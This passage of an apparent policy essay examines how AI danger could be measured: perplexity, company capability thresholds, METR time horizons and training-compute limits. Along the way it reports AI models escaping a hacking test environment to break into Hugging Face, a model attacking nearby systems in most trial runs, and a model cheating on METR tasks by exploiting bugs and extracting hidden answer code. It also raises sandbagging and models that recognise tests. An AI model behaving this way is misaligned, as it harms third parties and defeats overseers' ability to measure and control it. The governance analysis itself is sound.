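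Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI, each new model would raise the limit for the next one. A fixed comparison, such as human experts working without AI, would avoid this, but they don't specify one.

They do suggest a way to measure models. *Perplexity* describes how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The logarithm of perplexity averages how surprised the model was by the tokens that actually came next:

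$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If he used natural logarithms, as in the formula, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. He expects more transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches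 Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither the limit nor a date.

Perplexity would give inspectors a number, and developers already calculate it. But Pachocki measured it on OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders don't have. If OpenAI released the code so that other companies could run the same test, those companies could train on it and improve their scores without building more capable models. A common test would need text that every developer agreed to use but none had seen, and it would have to account for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

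The scale also has no point that corresponds to human ability, so a perplexity limit wouldn't show how smart a model was "relative to people". Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements made after the initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly increased what models can do. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

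## Capability thresholds on a continuous scale

AI companies have adopted limits on particular dangerous abilities, which are easier to test than intelligence in general. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three such abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it also needs them during development.

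### From a described ability to a required response

OpenAI first describes an ability in words. For example, a model reaches one of its High thresholds if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Evaluators can't let novices make weapons to test this, so they use substitutes, such as questions about troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model *may* have reached the threshold.

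A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then studies the scores, can ask for more evidence, and reaches what the framework calls a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company's top management can reject the group's recommendation. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

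The scores are the only precise part of this procedure, and a small difference in score may mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 0.79 on a virology test with a cutoff of 0.80. Two older Anthropic models had scored 0.845 and 0.89. Opus 4.6 did better than both across the company's wider set of biology tests, so its lower score on this test is poor evidence that it was less dangerous.

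Companies can also move a cutoff. In one Anthropic trial, experts used a model to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After consulting specialists, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be more helpful to trigger the warning. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, above both cutoffs. But if they had averaged 3, which is below the old cutoff and above the new one, a rival would have had to trust that Anthropic made the change for scientific reasons.

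### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's "Critical" level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

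In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked several critics of OpenAI whether this was Critical.

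Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the unreleased model looked "awfully" like one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that a plain reading would put the models over the threshold. But he could see how OpenAI might disagree, because the flaws the models used might not count as "all severity levels". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked whether the models had met it.

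They were arguing about wording, not about whether the attack had happened. A break-in at one company doesn't demonstrate an ability to attack "many" systems, so the breach alone probably didn't meet the first definition. The second fits better, but the framework doesn't define a hardened target or a novel strategy. OpenAI later wrote that it had rated Sol High and that a different model was the first it had designated Critical, so it evidently rated neither model in the breach Critical.

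OpenAI and its critics had already argued over the framework's wording in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to reach its High threshold for cyberattacks. Critics said that OpenAI had skipped a required safeguard against the model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that the safeguard applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework includes that condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so each side could cite part of the text.

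The different model was Astra, which had taken no part in the breach and which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

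OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also defeated the protections of a well-defended browser and operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do this across "many" well-protected systems. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so deciding that these successes were enough required judgment.

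OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. The framework may not have required it to, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. It restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it declared that Astra had crossed the line. In that declaration, it also said that it planned to release the model soon. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

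The Critical rating also depends on what a model can do, not on what it tends to do. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and tested whether its models would attack nearby systems instead of doing the tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of runs, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never tried. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that had learned to recognize such tests could also have avoided attacking.

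### Sixteen employees and a "gray zone"

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. The company tested Opus 4.6 on short research tasks to rule this out, since a model that fails at them can't do the job. But Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one task, it made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with the 4 times an expert had achieved.

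A model that passes these tests still might not be able to do the job, which includes long and poorly defined projects. The tests could no longer settle whether a model could do the job, so Anthropic said it would probably stop using them. Tests for different thresholds also gave inconsistent results. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests for the higher threshold but narrowly missed the mark for a lower one, which requires solving an average of more than 22.5 out of 45 hard software problems. It averaged 21.24.

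Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff instead. It asked 16 of them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software around the model. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then followed up with the five who had answered "likely" or "already". It reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

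Anthropic had some reason to ask again, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the model replacing a researcher, such as that it probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, criticizes this and several other features of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

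METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question the second time. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 percent. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

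METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but an outsider who had only the survey could not have known that.

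METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out. If AI ran all the experiments while people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously before any researcher's whole job was automated.

In its system card, Anthropic describes the finding as a "gray zone" and acknowledges that there is no "bright line" at which AI research ability becomes concerning. It also discloses that engineers who were short of time used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing the model. Anthropic didn't think this posed a significant risk, but a test is harder to trust when the model being tested has helped to debug it.

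### Halting at a two-month time horizon

There are also two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. A model can be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework doesn't define further, or it can make progress five times faster than in 2024, "sustainably for several months". The framework's example is an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks.

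In May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that a halt at this point would come too late. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the old speed would equal 30 months at the old speed, which the post rounds to three years. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would have built about six new generations of models before it had to stop. The post also objects that nobody has defined a generation. Even for the best-measured part of AI progress, the efficiency of a model's initial training, the estimated doubling time it cites ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

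Another complaint was that OpenAI alone judged whether its models met this threshold. Its report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but none for self-improvement. In June, an outside evaluator, METR (2026), tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it didn't meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI agreed, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the model below even the High threshold.

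The post instead proposes a numerical threshold, with OpenAI halting when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The post acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary but argues that committing to something concrete in advance matters more. Schelling's account of focal points supports this, because a round number linked to a familiar achievement gives people a reason to stop there.

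METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes three-quarters of the tasks that take a person 4 hours and one-quarter of those that take 36.

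Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task had forbidden, and in one case it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. So METR's result depends on how it scores those attempts. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of two working months, or about 350 hours, if the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, as the post assumes.

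| How METR treats cheating | Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval | A 40-hour limit | Time until two working months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not exceeded | 17 months |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Exceeded | 8 months |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Exceeded | Less than 6 weeks |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so a law with a 40-hour limit would have allowed or banned Sol depending on how the answers were scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full working weeks, so under the most generous scoring Sol was already close to the proposed halt.

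Neither extreme is obviously correct, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly. If a law used the usual method, a model that cheated more would get a lower score and so stay further from the limit. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

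Another problem, besides cheating, is that METR's current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Two working months is about 22 times as long. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make because someone has to spend two months doing a two-month task to time it.

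The choice of tasks matters even more. METR mostly uses software and research problems. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two minutes. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the tasks, the scoring and whether months are working months or calendar months, since two working months contain about 350 hours and two calendar months about 1,460.

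### Early triggers, outside evaluators and safety margins

Supporters of thresholds can answer some of these objections by applying the rule as soon as a developer can no longer show that a model is safe, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. OpenAI did this in August when it required its strictest security for Astra because the model "may have" critical abilities. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with software tools. The monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered, so the rule was a real burden. The two-week training pause is weaker evidence for thresholds, because OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face breach.

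When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, as AI R&D-4 would require, for every later frontier model that was more capable. It could then publish the report for Opus 4.6 without settling what the 16 employees had meant. This rule is a much brighter line than the original threshold, but it can also cover models that don't reach that threshold.

But writing a report is a much smaller burden than halting development. If companies had to halt whenever the danger was uncertain, they would have a strong reason to claim that they could rule it out, and the argument over the evidence would resume. As better models pass nearly every test, a requirement to halt unless the danger can be ruled out might also become a halt on every new frontier model. Some campaigners would welcome that, but governments would need to know that they were agreeing to it.

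Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to interpret a threshold in its own favor. METR found problems in the Anthropic survey that readers of the system card could not have found. But METR's independence was limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review and OpenAI had to approve the post about Sol. METR reported no objectionable changes in either case, but it warned that the public shouldn't treat its work on Sol as robust formal oversight. A treaty would need evaluators whom rival governments trust with their unreleased models.

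Evaluators also depend on the model showing its full ability, a problem missile inspectors don't have, because a missile can't change its own length during an inspection. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, as a risk that needs more research. METR observed Sol reasoning about the test environment.

A safety margin can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose a government decides that the danger begins at 350 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for Sol, by its usual method, was about 3.5 times the estimate, so the limit should be at most 100 hours. If evaluators test every two months and the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it could grow by a factor of 1.5 between tests, which brings the limit down to about 67 hours. That is still about four times the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. A limit below 16 hours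 would be measurable, but close to the estimates for models that companies already sell.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The post on self-improvement calls this an escape hatch. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than its rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. The clause still makes the line depend on what other developers do, so a developer that expects a rival to cross it first has less reason to prepare to stop. A treaty threshold would have the same problem unless the treaty bound all the leading developers.

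### Do dangerous abilities arrive abruptly?

Thresholds would be much easier to apply if dangerous abilities appeared all at once, because few models would then be near the line, just as few embryos are partly clones. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do appear suddenly. On certain tasks, including arithmetic, small models scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply once models passed a certain size.

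Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. A test that gave credit for each correct digit would show gradual improvement.

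The jumps can still matter for safety, because much real work is all or nothing. A cyberattack with 50 steps may fail if any step fails. It would then succeed 8 percent of the time at 95 percent reliability per step, and 61 percent of the time at 99 percent. But an attack with 10 steps would become practical earlier, and one with 500 steps later. Each attack might become practical fairly abruptly, at a different point, while the general ability to carry out attacks improved smoothly.

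Recent measurements mostly show gradual gains. METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. On a set of creative biology questions, three successive Anthropic models scored 0.488, 0.524 and 0.603. Biologists with doctorates had scored 0.14 on some of the same questions. Anthropic warned that gradual gains like these could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which models cross an important threshold unnoticed.

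Individual models sometimes jump ahead. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, which was released two months earlier, though the wide interval makes the size of the jump uncertain. Astra was much better than Sol at building attacks. A lawmaker could have drawn a line between those two models, but the gap wouldn't have lasted, because the next model from OpenAI or a competitor could fall anywhere inside it.

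An existing model can also improve without new training. On a task to speed up a piece of software, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speedup with experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The same model was therefore below a 40-hour threshold with the standard tools and above it with the experimental ones, so a developer could pass an inspection and then cross the threshold by changing the tools.

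Full automation stands out on the scale even without a jump in capability. OpenAI's Critical definitions refer to attacks "without human intervention" and to "fully automated" research, and Anthropic's AI R&D-4 also requires full automation. Like "no gas," zero human involvement is conspicuous because nobody has to negotiate how much is allowed. In the dispute over Hugging Face, the critics argued about severity levels, but none questioned that the models had acted on their own. However, METR's objection still applies to AI research, where progress could become dangerously fast while people were still doing part of the work.

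## Training compute as a measurable substitute

Evaluators can test a model's abilities only after someone has built it. A limit on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, can apply before then. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They settle for compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer trains it.

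### What makes compute easy to regulate

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to help identify which models count as "general-purpose" under the European Union's AI Act. The Commission considered a precise list of abilities unfeasible. It chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

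For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, the usual formula of 6*ND* gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is almost four times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than half of California's 10²⁶.

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Unused parameters require no computation, so the correct estimate counts only those in use and comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

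Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 16,000 H100s would take about 56 days to train the 405-billion-parameter model. An inspector could therefore check a developer's description of its model against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran.

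Developers have to reserve the chips for a large training run in advance, so they know roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP, which can be before training begins.

The chips are also hard to make in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Governments that controlled these few suppliers could track nearly every new AI chip from the factory onwards, whereas nobody has a comparable way to track ideas or data.

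### What the existing thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines of 2025 | 10²³ | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, risk assessments, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | For large developers, a published safety framework |
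| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Transparency reports, and for large developers published safety protocols |

None of these laws forbids anyone to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records the threshold in the American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The RAISE Act takes effect a year after SB 53 and uses the same threshold, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

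The EU also uses its compute thresholds as a rule to sort most models, and corrects mistakes with a standard based on what a model can do. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to be among the most advanced, and its developer can try to prove otherwise. At the lower threshold, the guidelines give the example of a model that used 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech. It isn't general-purpose, so the duties for general-purpose models don't apply. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

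The Commission has already raised one of these thresholds. Its consultation draft used 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines use 10²³. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research nonprofits, which it didn't think the law should cover.

Some governments want to raise the higher threshold too. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany were pressing for an increase to ease the burden on their own companies. He reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model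 Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

Regulators can cope with some of this growth when crossing the threshold only means more paperwork. A ban at the same threshold would affect far more companies each year, and they would all have a reason to lobby against it. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would go further than the laws in the table by using a compute threshold for a temporary pause on advanced AI.

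### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would use compute to forbid training outright. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three limits on training:

- *10²⁴ FLOP.* Nobody may use more than this to train a model, though the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.
- *10²³ FLOP.* Nobody may use more than this for further training of a model that already exists.
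- *10²² FLOP.* Anyone who wants to use more than this needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.

A separate limit on hardware would require anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At half speed, which is more realistic, the larger run would take four years. The hardware limit would therefore make it very slow to break the training limit in secret.

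A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers have already used to train models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much, and between 50 and 100 models were above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and it describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

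The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission aims to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to measure the compute used in training. The laser treaty's test, by contrast, depends on what the designers intended.

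Scher and colleagues cite the laser treaty as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists, but they note that its wording would not stop someone from making such a weapon by accident, a gap they consider unacceptable for superintelligence. Their precedent for numerical limits is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

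### How efficiency moves the danger

A kiloton of explosive power does as much damage today as it did in 1974, but the same amount of training compute now produces a much more capable model than it did a few years ago. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years it takes to fall tenfold is

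$$t = \frac{1}{\log_{10} g}$$

Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 for *g*. The post that criticized OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement cited doubling times for training efficiency from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which correspond to *g* values of about 6 and 1.8. Progress could be faster still if AI systems took over much of the research, as in the hypothetical examples in the last two rows of this table.

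| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Basis | Time for a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP to fall to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Slow end of the range | 4.0 years |
| 3 | The estimate in the MIRI draft | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Fast end of the range | 1.3 years |
| 16 | Hypothetical | 0.8 years |
| 60 | Hypothetical | 0.6 years |

At the MIRI rate, a law that banned training above 10²⁶ FLOP to prevent a particular danger would have to lower its limit to 10²⁵ after about two years to keep the same protection. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Governments might get little warning of another such advance.

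The EU's compute threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, which use more compute as companies spend more on training. Raising it, as France and Germany want, is consistent with that purpose. A ban is meant to prevent a fixed level of danger, so its threshold would have to fall as more efficient training made it possible to reach that level with less compute each year. A government that later turned the EU's threshold into a ban would therefore have to start lowering it instead of raising it.

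### Gains that the count misses

Early compute rules focused on pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses this as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time compute have become relatively more important.

The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning has still weakened the connection between a model's total compute and its abilities. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. OpenAI had focused more on training after the text-prediction phase, which improved the model more per dollar. A limit just below GPT-4.5's total could therefore have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5, the more capable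 model.

Limits on training also leave out *run-time compute*, the computation used when someone runs a model. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5 percent of attempts, and a program can check whether each answer works. If the user runs it 50 times, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 92 percent. Models can also use run-time compute to reason for longer before answering.

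Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that regulating by training compute could fail entirely, because extra compute at run time might make a model below the limit as capable as one above it. He also notes that extra run-time compute stops helping at some point, and that someone who increased it 100,000-fold for a model like GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of most of it. A law could count run-time compute too, but then a model's legal status would depend on how people used it.

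*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The second limit roughly equals the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. One difficulty is that a company could reach that speed by running a fairly ordinary model for millions of customers.

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which can give the small model much of the larger one's ability for far less compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a small one on its output. The EU's guidelines leave out the larger model's training compute, so the small model stays below 10²⁵. Aguirre would include it, which puts the small model at about 1.05 × 10²⁶. New York's original RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models if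 their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI draft would forbid further training above 10²³ FLOP, a limit more than a hundred times lower.

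These differences matter for a treaty because two governments could agree on a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and still disagree about whether a given model exceeds it. They can fix this by writing down what counts, as the EU has already done in detail. Under the EU's rules, for example, if a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and uses only the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It is harder to choose counting rules that will still reflect how dangerous models are as training methods change.

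### The dispute over thresholds

The main criticism and the main defense of compute thresholds both date from 2024. The criticism came from Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, who wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

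Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect measure. They defend it as an initial filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, and would supplement it with capability tests. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, consider compute a good means of regulating AI that depends on large amounts of it, but expect better hardware and software to make many compute-based measures less effective over time.

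Hooker's criticism is much stronger against a ban than against a filter. The developer of a harmless model caught by a filter has to complete some tests and reports, but under a ban the model couldn't be built, so no test could show that it was harmless. If a dangerous model falls below a filter's threshold, regulators may still catch it by other means, as the EU can by designating models below its threshold. A ban based only on compute would have no such second check. Heim and Koessler's defense therefore doesn't show that compute could define what a ban prohibits.

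One proposal is further work on *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations in a training run for how efficiently the developer used them. If a new method achieved the same results with a third of the operations, each operation would count as three. A limit on effective compute would therefore keep up with progress in training methods. But measuring efficiency requires comparing the abilities of models trained with different methods, and developers could dispute the tests. Developers may also not know how efficient a new method is until they have used it in a large run, so the measure would lose much of the advantage of being available before training.

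More recent work has mostly kept compute as a filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) says compute thresholds are useful for pre-screening models that may be highly capable, but not for governing what happens after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance rather than compute, as general-purpose AI that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition keeps up with progress, but it wouldn't work for a permanent ban because some AI would always meet it.

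### Lower limits and hidden chips

Governments could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the limit on a schedule. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year, they could cut the limit at the same rate. Everyone would know the number in advance, so it would still be a bright line. But a limit that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below 10²² in a little over four years, and the MIRI draft leaves training below 10²² unmonitored, partly so that hobbyists don't break the rules by accident.

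The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to drop too. At the same rate, a cap of 16 H100s would fall to one chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor them even if they could.

A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶ operations but just over two days to perform 10²⁴. About 130 chips, which would fit in one room, could do the smaller run in six months.

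Inspectors already don't know where many chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. A separate Epoch catalog of large data centers gave the locations of only 15 percent. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, especially at the largest sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of an agreement's tasks to become unworkable as the limit falls. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones would remain feasible for longer.

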